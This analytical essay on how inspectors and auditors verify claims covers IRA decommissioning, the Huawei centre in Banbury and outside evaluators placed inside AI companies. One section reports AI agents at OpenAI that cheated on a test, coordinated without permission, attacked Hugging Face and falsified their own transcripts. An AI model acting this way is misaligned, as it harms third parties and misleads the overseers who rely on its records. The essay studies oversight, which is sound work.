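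The witnesses were Harold Good, a former president of the Methodist Church in Ireland, and Alec Reid, a Catholic priest. Good and Reid wrote in *Joint Statement by Reverend Harold Good and Father Alec Reid* (2005) that someone closely involved in the peace process had approached each of them, and that after consultations they heard they had been accepted. They stressed that the IRA had not appointed them, but did not name who had. Under the 2004 plan, the governments would have nominated the witnesses, so the public would at least have known who chose them.

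The Irish Times' *IICD report* prints the full text of the commission's finding of 26 September. The commission said it had verified the disposal of "very large quantities of arms", including rifles, machine guns, missiles and explosives. It also said it believed these were all the arms the IRA had.

Five people with no known ties to one another's employers watched the IRA's weapons being disposed of, which was strong evidence that the disposal happened. The evidence that it covered all the IRA's weapons was indirect. In 2004 the security forces on both sides of the border had supplied estimates of the IRA's holdings, which agreed with each other, and the commission found its inventory consistent with them. But the estimates were ranges, as de Chastelain explained to reporters, so an inventory could be consistent with them and still be incomplete. To take invented numbers, if the estimate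 for one kind of rifle was 800 to 1,000 and the commission counted 850, the IRA could still have had another 150.

De Chastelain gave other reasons for thinking the IRA had disclosed everything. Its representative had told him so. Much of the ammunition arrived loose and in many sizes, which suggested that members had collected it from scattered hiding places. The security forces had also passed on second-hand reports of IRA members searching the country for weapons. When a reporter asked why he was so convinced, de Chastelain conceded that he might be wrong.

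The security forces had supplied their estimates in confidence, and the commission was keeping its inventory secret, so the public had to trust that the two matched.

The estimates were still valuable, because they were the main evidence that had not come from the IRA. The Broken Elbow says that Libya, which sent large arms shipments in the 1980s, later gave Britain a full list of them. If the estimates drew on that list, the IRA would have had trouble keeping back many Libyan weapons unnoticed, though it could more easily have kept back guns bought privately in Florida.

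Good and Reid could add little on whether all the IRA's arms had been decommissioned, because they had watched the same events as the commission. They nevertheless said in their statement that the arms were gone "beyond any shadow of doubt", which was much firmer than de Chastelain's answers to the press that day.

### Unionist doubts and later intelligence

Many unionists were unconvinced. De Chastelain said he could understand why people who had suffered at the hands of paramilitaries would ask "why take the word of these three foreigners".

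Paisley reportedly had a more specific reason for doubt. According to a 2010 book by the academic Mary-Alice Clancy, quoted in The Broken Elbow, he told Irish officials that he had asked Reid whether any of the weapons looked as if they came from the 1990s. Reid said no, called them "rusty and dust-covered", and went on like this until Good intervened. This contradicts what Nieminen told reporters about modern weapons. But the story passed from Reid to Paisley to Irish officials, and then into an American copy of their record, which Clancy cites only as private information. It is weak evidence about the weapons, though it may indicate what Paisley believed.

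In January 2006 the commission reconsidered its assessment of the previous September, because security sources in Northern Ireland had told it that some individuals and groups in the IRA had kept a range of arms, including handguns. The sources had no indication that the quantities were substantial or that the leadership had approved. The commission asked the Garda, the Irish police, whose sources had produced no intelligence of retained weapons. It also asked the IRA, whose leaders questioned their commanders and reported that no arms remained under their control. IICD's *Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* concluded that, "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", the September assessment was still correct. The Broken Elbow describes this report as an admission that the IRA had kept some arms, but the report only relays that claim and then rejects it.

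The January report also says that the original finding carried a caveat, because the IRA could not guarantee that a few weapons had not gone astray over the years. The written September report does not include this caveat, though de Chastelain came close to it at the press conference when he mentioned that some arms might have been lost after the person looking after them died.

Two weeks later, the Independent Monitoring Commission, which reported to the two governments on paramilitary activity, took a different view. It had received reports of retained weapons of several kinds. It said the material went beyond what might have been expected to miss decommissioning, according to extracts in The Irish Times' *IMC report on IRA and loyalist groups*. *Statement by Ian Paisley* (2006) said the commission's report was "far from being a clean bill of health". *IMC misleads on IRA decommissioning*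 (2006), in the Irish magazine Magill, objected that the commission had ignored contrary Garda evidence that it had held since at least 19 January.

In April 2006 the monitors said that any retained arms "would have been withheld under local control despite the instructions of the leadership", a passage the British government quoted in a parliamentary answer to the MP Philip Dunne. On The Broken Elbow's reading, neither body ever explained what happened to the weapons. According to a summary on CAIN (2015), the Northern Ireland police and the security service MI5 judged in October 2015 that the IRA still had access to some weapons but had not organised any purchases of new ones since 2011.

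These reports suggest that the claim of completeness was a little too strong, and that the commission should have put its caveat in the finding itself. None of them casts doubt on the destruction that the commissioners saw.

The DUP entered government with Sinn Féin in May 2007, about twenty months after the finding. By then the monitors had issued several more reports on the IRA's conduct, and Sinn Féin had agreed to support the police. Clancy argues that what Paisley heard from Reid had made the DUP insist harder on that support. If so, the DUP responded to a finding it only partly believed by asking for something it could observe directly.

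### Where the inventory went

The commission said in 2005 that it would keep the inventory until its mandate was complete. De Chastelain told reporters that the two governments would then receive it and that reporters would eventually be able to see it. He said the delay was necessary because no paramilitary group wanted to appear to be disarming faster than its rivals.

The commission closed in March 2011 without giving the inventory to either government. Its final report warned that releasing details could encourage attacks on groups that had disarmed and deter groups from handing over arms that came to light later. Owen Paterson, then the British minister for Northern Ireland, quotes this warning in *Written Ministerial Statement Final Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*. The commission sent its records to the US State Department for safekeeping, and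 Paterson said the commissioners had made this decision independently.

Peter Robinson, who had succeeded Paisley as head of the DUP and of the Northern Ireland government, said the public had a right to know what the groups had handed over. A more hard-line unionist, Jim Allister, called the process a "decommissioning con job". *Weapons and security bodies are decommissioned* (2011), from the opposing side's Republican News, reports both reactions. It also reports that the IRA had cooperated only on condition that the quantities stayed secret, and that an inventory might have confirmed a widespread belief that loyalist groups, the IRA's armed opponents, had kept many of their weapons.

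Britain and Ireland can release the inventory whenever they both consider it appropriate, according to *Minister Shatter publishes the Final Report of Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*, an Irish government notice published by MerrionStreet. Storing the inventory in Washington makes it harder for either government to alter or leak it, but nobody has set a date for its release. If the inventory was supposed to keep the commissioners honest by allowing their work to be checked later, an indefinite delay weakens that incentive. A fixed date, say thirty years on, would have protected the groups for most of their members' active lives and still promised historians access.

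### The Microsoft–OpenAI panel

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced an expert panel for a possible future commercial dispute. Parts of their partnership were due to end when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to OpenAI's (2025) summary of the new terms, an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

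OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service also ran until AGI. Microsoft's rights to the models and products ran through 2032 regardless of the panel's decision.

The announcement did not specify who would appoint the panel, its size or the expertise its members would need. Nor did it specify what evidence they would see, what standard they would apply, how long they could take or whether they would publish reasons. The contract may have covered all of this. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Outsiders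 knew only of an older definition, which The Information had reported in 2024. It counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, which an accountant could assess about as well as a computer scientist.

The missing appointment rules mattered because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late verification. If Microsoft could veto members and no deadline applied, it could have kept collecting its share of revenue while the seats stayed empty. If OpenAI could choose the members, the panel would have given Microsoft little protection.

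The clause lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 the companies announced that revenue payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, subject to a cap but "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. Willison took this to mean the AGI clause was dead, and noted that The Verge had concluded the same.

The companies had replaced an expert judgement with dates and a cap, which anyone can check. That is sensible in a dispute about dividing money, but it does not help governments that need to know whether a rival is secretly training a dangerous model.

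### Giving both rivals everything

Two rivals could also agree to share the evidence and let each draw its own conclusions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial version of this. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans AI training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The two states would be the first members of an executive council, and a technical body would coordinate verification. Because the parties distrust each other, the agreement would also support American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance independently.

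In the purest version of this design, the technical body must give both states everything it collects, unfiltered. Its staff would break this rule if they softened a finding or left out an awkward file. Each government's own analysts study the material, so neither government has to trust a jointly chosen chair. The governments may still disagree about what the evidence shows, but both will have the same files.

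The main drawback is that each side's secrets go straight to its rival. Scher and colleagues accept that verification risks leaking sensitive information. The other side could learn from full training logs how to get more out of each chip, which would be perverse under an agreement that also restricts research into better algorithms. An inspected party that expects this may fight harder to keep material away from the technical body. The IRA, which would not even allow photographs, would not have accepted such terms.

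Other countries would also gain little. The coalition is supposed to include as many states as possible, but a state outside the council would rely on the United States and China for information about compliance, and would have to decide how much to believe them.

### What a second panel adds

Agreement between two groups of experts who examine the same claim should count as stronger evidence than one group's conclusion. How much stronger depends on whether the same trick could fool both groups.

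In the one-panel example at the start, with d = 0.9, f = 0.05 and q = 0.2, the panel cleared 56 of the 200 violations and 768 of the 800 innocent cases, so a cleared case had a 6.8% chance of being a violation.

Suppose a second panel clears cases at the same rates as the first, and the two fail independently. Of the cases the first panel cleared, the second clears 28% of the 56 violations, or about 15.7, and 96% of the 768 innocent cases, or about 737.3. The chance of a violation after both panels find compliance is then 15.7/(15.7 + 737.3), or about 2.1%.

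Suppose instead that both panels rely on evidence from the inspected party, and that q, the chance that somebody has doctored it well enough to deceive them both, is one fifth. In those cases both panels report compliance whatever the truth, so they clear 40 violations and 160 innocent cases. In the rest the evidence is sound and the panels err independently. Each misses a tenth of the remaining 160 violations, so both miss a hundredth, or 1.6. Each clears 95% of the remaining 640 innocent cases, so both clear 90.25%, or 577.6. In total, both panels clear 41.6 violations and 737.6 innocent cases, so violations make up 41.6/(41.6 + 737.6), or about 5.3%, of the cases that both clear.

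In symbols, with p for the starting belief, the chance of a violation after two findings of compliance is pV/(pV + (1 − p)N). V and N are the chances that both panels clear a violation and an innocent case:

- If the panels fail independently, V = [1 − (1 − q)d]² and N = [1 − (1 − q)f]².
- If the same doctored evidence deceives both, V = q + (1 − q)(1 − d)² and N = q + (1 − q)(1 − f)².

Even the second version is optimistic, because it assumes that honest panels miss different violations. If the inspected party leaves a building off its list, both panels will miss it. If the two panels miss the same violations whenever the evidence is genuine but incomplete, together they clear 56 violations, as many as one panel did alone, and the answer is about 7.1%.

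| Panels reporting compliance, each with q = 0.2 | Chance of a violation |
| --- | --- |
| One panel | 6.8% |
| Two panels that fail independently | 2.1% |
| Two panels that the same doctored evidence can deceive | 5.3% |
| Two panels that can be deceived together and also miss the same violations | 7.1% |

A government that would stay in an agreement only if the figure was below 5% would stay in the second case and leave in the others. On completeness, Good and Reid were close to the last case, because they saw only what the IRA had brought to the commission.

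Two panels also accuse more innocent parties than one. A single panel with these values wrongly reports a violation in 32 of the 800 innocent cases. With two panels, at least one wrongly reports a violation in about 63 of those cases. The agreement needs a rule for what happens when the panels disagree.

The strongest argument for a second panel is that each rival can appoint one. Suppose each government puts q at 0 for its own panel and 0.5 for its rival's, and the panels fail independently. By each government's estimate, its own panel clears 20 of the 200 violations and the rival's clears 55% of those, so 11 violations are cleared by both. Both panels also clear 741 of the 800 innocent cases. Each government then puts the chance of a violation after two clearances at 11/752, or about 1.5%, so both stay. With only one panel, the government that appointed it put the chance at 2.6% and its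 rival put it at 12.4%. A third country that puts q at 0.5 for both panels would still put the chance at about 7.4% after both had cleared a case.

That result again requires the panels to use different sources. If one panel studies a company's training logs, the other could start from chipmakers' sales records and the electricity supply to the company's data centres. A company that wanted to hide a training run would then have to falsify its own files and get its suppliers to falsify theirs.

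## Access to evidence on the inspected party's premises

An inspected party that will not let its files leave the building may still let a panel in to read them. The two sides usually agree on the terms of the visit beforehand, when only the inspected party knows what the files contain. If the terms favor the inspected party, even a skilled panel may find very little.

### The terms of a visit

A panel's scope is the set of questions, dates, sites and systems it may examine. A narrow scope does little harm if readers notice it, but if a panel studies one fortnight and finds nothing wrong, readers can easily think it has cleared the whole year. The best questions also tend to come up after the panel has started reading, so Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors free to adjust the scope as issues emerge.

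In two days a panel can read summaries and talk to a few people, but it will struggle to follow up an odd entry in a log. It may also realise only after leaving which file it should have asked for. A right to return can therefore be more useful than an extra day on the first visit.

The detection probability d depends on how the records are sampled. If a violation has left traces in k records and the panel receives a random share s of all the records, the chance that it receives at least one trace is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. With s = 0.3, that is 30% for a single trace, about 66% for three and about 97% for ten. A panel with this share can therefore describe widespread conduct fairly well and still miss a rare, serious act. The formula fails if the host picks the records, because the host can leave out every trace. The panel needs to draw the sample itself, or at least know the rule used to draw it.

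Interviews can reveal records that the panel did not know about. They work best when staff believe they will not lose their jobs for speaking candidly, and when the panel chooses whom to see, because a host that picks the interviewees can hide a problem without asking anyone to lie.

Tools include computers, search software and the means to run tests as well as read about them. Pay matters because auditors who depend on a client may hesitate to offend it. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Refusing a fee helps, but a panel that hopes to be invited back still has a reason to please its host.

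### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Britain arranged unusually deep access to the products of Huawei, a Chinese company whose equipment was used in British telephone networks. The government worried that China might use the equipment to spy on the networks or disrupt them. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where specialists examined the company's source code, the form of software that programmers write. The specialists held high-level British security clearances but were employed by Huawei.

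A parliamentary committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself. A government review that year still left the staff on Huawei's payroll, partly because employees could get access to the company's code and engineers more easily than officials could. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, took a leading role in senior appointments.

The government also created an oversight board in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telephone companies. The board published annual reports from 2015. Outside accountants checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre. Huawei had to accept that GCHQ, which also breaks into foreign networks, would learn about flaws in equipment Huawei sold around the world.

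The inspectors read source code, but telephone equipment runs binaries, the machine-readable files that software tools build from the source. If the two did not match, the inspectors could have spent months on harmless code while the network ran something else. One way to check is to build a new binary from the inspected source and compare it bit by bit with the one in use. A match is called binary equivalence.

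The check is difficult because two builds of the same source can differ even when nobody has tampered with either. Build tools may write the date or a folder name into the file, and some produce slightly different output each time. A tightly controlled process can remove these differences, but the board found that Huawei's process was badly controlled. The company did not keep good track of which component versions went into a product, and some of its tools were obsolete or could not give the same result twice. As a result, a malicious change could have been hidden among many harmless differences.

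In 2018 the board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently dealt with the risks to national security. Two reasons were the missing proof of equivalence and Huawei's poor control of software from other suppliers. In 2019 the board again gave only limited assurance and found no material progress on the problems raised a year earlier. The centre had found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in the software for one 4G base station. Anyone fixing a flaw in OpenSSL would have had to find and update every affected copy.

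The access therefore worked well for finding bad engineering in the code that Huawei had supplied. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, did not think that the defects came from Chinese state interference. But the inspectors could not certify that the networks ran the code they had read. Years of expert access did not solve that problem, because a fix depended on Huawei changing how it built its software.

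The board published harsh findings even though Huawei had a place on it. The government chaired the board and could restrict Huawei's sales, which gave the company a reason to keep cooperating with its critics. Britain banned new Huawei equipment from its 5G networks in 2020, and the immediate cause was American sanctions on the company's chip supply.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks cooperated without permission to cheat on the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI invited three outsiders to study how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents'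 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access in enough detail to show what effect each condition of the visit had.

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions METR had publicly proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed.

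OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. The company says agents had been communicating without permission during training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. The scope excluded both matters, as well as the origins of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them. Readers can learn a lot from the investigation about what the agents did in that period, but much less about whether something similar will happen again.

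#### How the sample grew

The investigators first had two days on the premises. They began with some of the messages the agents had exchanged and about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of messages. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

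On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI preferred to continue without it, saying that it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything. It also invited them back for 5 and 6 August, when they tested how complete the transcripts were by drawing messages at random and searching for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages related to the attack to a transcript they had.

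OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and concluded that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The company then collected a larger set and invited them back for 15 and 16 August. This time it selected the transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board during the period. The investigators now had about 1,300 transcripts, including the earlier ones, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

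The investigators tested the larger set with 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and believed that agents in the set had produced another six. One miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%, so the set was nearly complete for agents that used the board. But individual transcripts had gaps, and the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

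In the formula above, going from 30% to 90% of the records triples the chance of receiving a trace that appears only once. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, because it could have held them to the first two days. But they had no right to return, and without the invitation they would have had to publish with the smaller set or not at all.

Like the comparison of source code and binaries at Banbury, the tracing test checks one record against another. It is weaker against a dishonest host, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts and could in principle have removed matching entries from each. The investigators saw no sign of this, and OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted.

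#### AI analysis and falsified records

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search the company's systems directly and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not run experiments on the main model involved in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and its own researchers could not use it either.

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if they had averaged only two million, one person at 250 words a minute would have needed about 65 working years to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models. The investigators took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free credits for this work, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

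The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they say they had to defer substantially to the AI analysis.

GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators were using it to examine the conduct of its own copies. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of it lying to them, but were not confident that they would have detected one. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could have made that agent's conduct look more innocent. An open-weight model from another developer, run on OpenAI's machines, might have been a useful check on part of the data.

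The agents had falsified passages in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Logs that reveal later changes would not necessarily have helped, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them.

The investigators learned of the falsification only on their third visit. If the earlier set of about 285 transcripts had the same share of falsified ones, it contained about 20 that an earlier search for deception had missed. The return visits therefore helped by giving the investigators both more to read and time to look again.

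This case does not fit neatly into the model introduced at the start, where q, the probability of an unfaithful report, covers the chance that somebody has compromised the evidence. A relying party would normally suspect the company of doing this, but here OpenAI could have been honest and still have handed over records that its agents had altered.

#### What OpenAI let them publish

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. The report opens with a statement that, apart from cases noted in the text, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

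Readers can learn from that statement whether they are missing something important, if they trust the investigators' judgement of importance. The statement does not cover changes that removed no information. OpenAI also gave feedback on drafts, and in response the investigators edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Outsiders cannot compare the versions to see whether any of these edits softened the account.

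The private version quoted more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets, with angle brackets around any part whose meaning they were unsure of. They left out one excerpt because even a paraphrase might have given a false sense of precision.

The limit matters because several of the questions were about the agents' motives. Readers who see the original words can disagree with the investigators about what an agent was trying to do. This is harder with a paraphrase, which already reflects one interpretation. The brackets at least show readers which text was paraphrased. Letting the investigators choose the 30 excerpts was also much better than letting OpenAI choose them.

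#### The critics and the defence

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to the six days and the heavy use of AI agents, and concludes that the result is "not exactly a complete study". The investigators would agree about the limits, since several that the article lists come from their own report. The article's broader complaint is that OpenAI decides what outsiders investigate.

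The investigators' account adds another reason for caution. METR depends on good working relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues say they were aware that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. A relying party could reasonably raise its q a little as a result, although an investigator who had not disclosed the same pressure would deserve more suspicion.

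They still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. While its own inquiry was still going on, OpenAI answered their questions, supplied over a thousand unredacted transcripts and raised the limits on how fast they could analyse them. They think this cooperation sets a strong precedent, and that they could not have done anything similar in the time without AI help.

The defence is persuasive on the questions the investigators were allowed to study. They measured how incomplete their data was, got more, and reported the errors of their own tools. But the defence does not answer the objection about scope, because even flawless answers to OpenAI's seven questions would leave the safeguards unexamined. The only source on the safeguards is OpenAI's own report, which the investigators did not see before publication.

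### Evaluators who stay

The incident helped persuade Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that outsiders needed a more permanent place inside AI companies. In September he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that each leading company give "employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess training processes as well as finished models. He committed Anthropic to this at once, without waiting for its rivals.

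Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because bank supervisors work for a public authority and have legal powers to demand records, while embedded evaluators have whatever access the company agrees to give them.

OpenAI quickly promised to match the offer. Sam Altman made the pledge on 12 September, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Ten days later OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one of them was that companies should have time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that the company broke a promise.

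#### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders from six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

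The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. Each signatory can therefore choose its own evaluator and negotiate its own terms. The accord also commits companies to less than the September pledges did, since an external auditor could assess a company's controls with far less access than an employee has.

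#### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would fail that test because of the joint business group, even if its staff are honest.

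METR has a stronger arrangement, which began in October and gives its six staff inside Anthropic roughly the same access as an employee. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment risks. That could alert the evaluators to problems they would not have known to ask about.

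Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to METR. Excluding architecture could affect a check of the compute ceiling in the earlier example, because a company might well count the number of parameters as architecture. METR would then have to estimate compute from chips and running hours, if its access covered those.

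Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing what they cover. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open, so the final terms seem to have come from bargaining.

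Anthropic is building three tiers of access, and so far only METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a company risk report, a kind of review METR also does. The tiers let Anthropic begin cautiously with an unfamiliar evaluator. They also let Anthropic reward an evaluator with more access, since it decides whether SecureBio moves up after its review.

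#### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company is giving them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team is assessing whether training encouraged models to work covertly against OpenAI's intentions, whether they have done so and whether anyone would notice. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. Transluce is spending about six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

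Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. ITPro reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some results. The work is probably useful, but it is closer to technical help than to inspection.

| Arrangement | People and time | Subject | Contact with staff | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
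| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Three people, six days | Seven questions about one incident | Nine researchers, at the investigators' request | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, ongoing | Risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
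| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Covert misbehaviour by models | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | About six weeks | OpenAI's alignment tests | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | No public results about internal-only models |

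*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees. None can read the Slack messages in which OpenAI's staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which might well deter employees from sharing bad news about a manager.

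Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo cannot find the records and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would not know whether the engineer was mistaken or OpenAI was unwilling to confirm an embarrassing fact. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives it some control over which true statements reach the public.

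Fear of dismissal could reduce candour further. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. thezvi does not claim to know whether the dismissals were justified, but expects them to discourage others either way. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and wondered why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

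OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, Boise State Public Radio reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results, which is more than many outside testers have had.

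The pilots are an improvement on six days, as four months may be enough for Apollo to follow up a suspicion. OpenAI has also already let outsiders look for serious weaknesses. In an exercise METR published in October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. But none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first task Amodei gave embedded evaluators. By late November, OpenAI had not delivered the employee-like access that Altman promised.

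### Four levels of assurance

Each evaluator works under different terms, so readers need a way to compare their findings. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by how much the auditors accept without verification.

| Level | What the audit involves | Proposed use or status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company, mainly to assess a particular system | The best of current practice, and a starting point for all frontier developers |
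| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the relevant systems and organisational processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The August investigation at OpenAI probably belongs near AAL-1. It studied one incident using data the company had collected, although it tested that data for completeness instead of simply accepting it. METR's position at Anthropic looks more like an attempt at AAL-2, because METR's staff can move between projects and compare what people say with what they see in the systems. OpenAI's pilots offer deep access to a few subjects but are too narrow to give a view of the whole company.

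The Huawei centre shows why the upper levels are hard to reach. Its staff had years to work, access to source code and the backing of a government, but they still could not prove that they were reading the right software. AI evaluators will face a similar problem if they have to show that the model they tested is the one the company uses, or that the training records they read cover every run.

A single grade can also hide an important weakness. An evaluator might have excellent access to a company's models but none to its staff, and a relying party worried about concealed training runs would care more about access to staff. Any grade should therefore be published with the terms of access it is based on.

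Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when their main assumptions stop being true, because AI systems can change enough within days or weeks to make a conclusion misleading. Evaluators who remain on the premises can notice such a change and withdraw a finding. Apollo's team is due to leave OpenAI after four months, and readers of its findings may then have to rely on OpenAI to tell them about such changes.

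## Custody of samples, files and logs

Inspectors guard against forgeries and mix-ups with a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each piece of evidence, when, and in what condition. If the record has a gap, a party relying on the evidence cannot rule out cheating, although the gap does not prove that anyone cheated.

### From collection to storage

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has an unusually detailed procedure for handling samples, partly because a false report of nerve gas could help to start a war. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors choose what to sample, but the host's own staff normally take the sample while the inspectors watch. This lets the inspectors see if someone switches the bottle, but it does not help if the host cleaned the tank a week earlier.

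Contaminated equipment can also spoil a sample. Before a United Nations (2013) mission collected samples in Syria, its chemists prepared wipes with pure solvent, sealed them in clean vials and filmed the process. At least one inspector then kept each sample in their possession until it reached the mission's office. Tamper-proof seals or an inspector's physical possession protected it on the way to the Netherlands, where OPCW laboratory staff took custody of it. A receipt was issued only after every seal had been checked. A broken seal is a sign that somebody may have opened the container, but it doesn't show what they did to the contents. Checking seals also can't detect anything that happened before the container was sealed.

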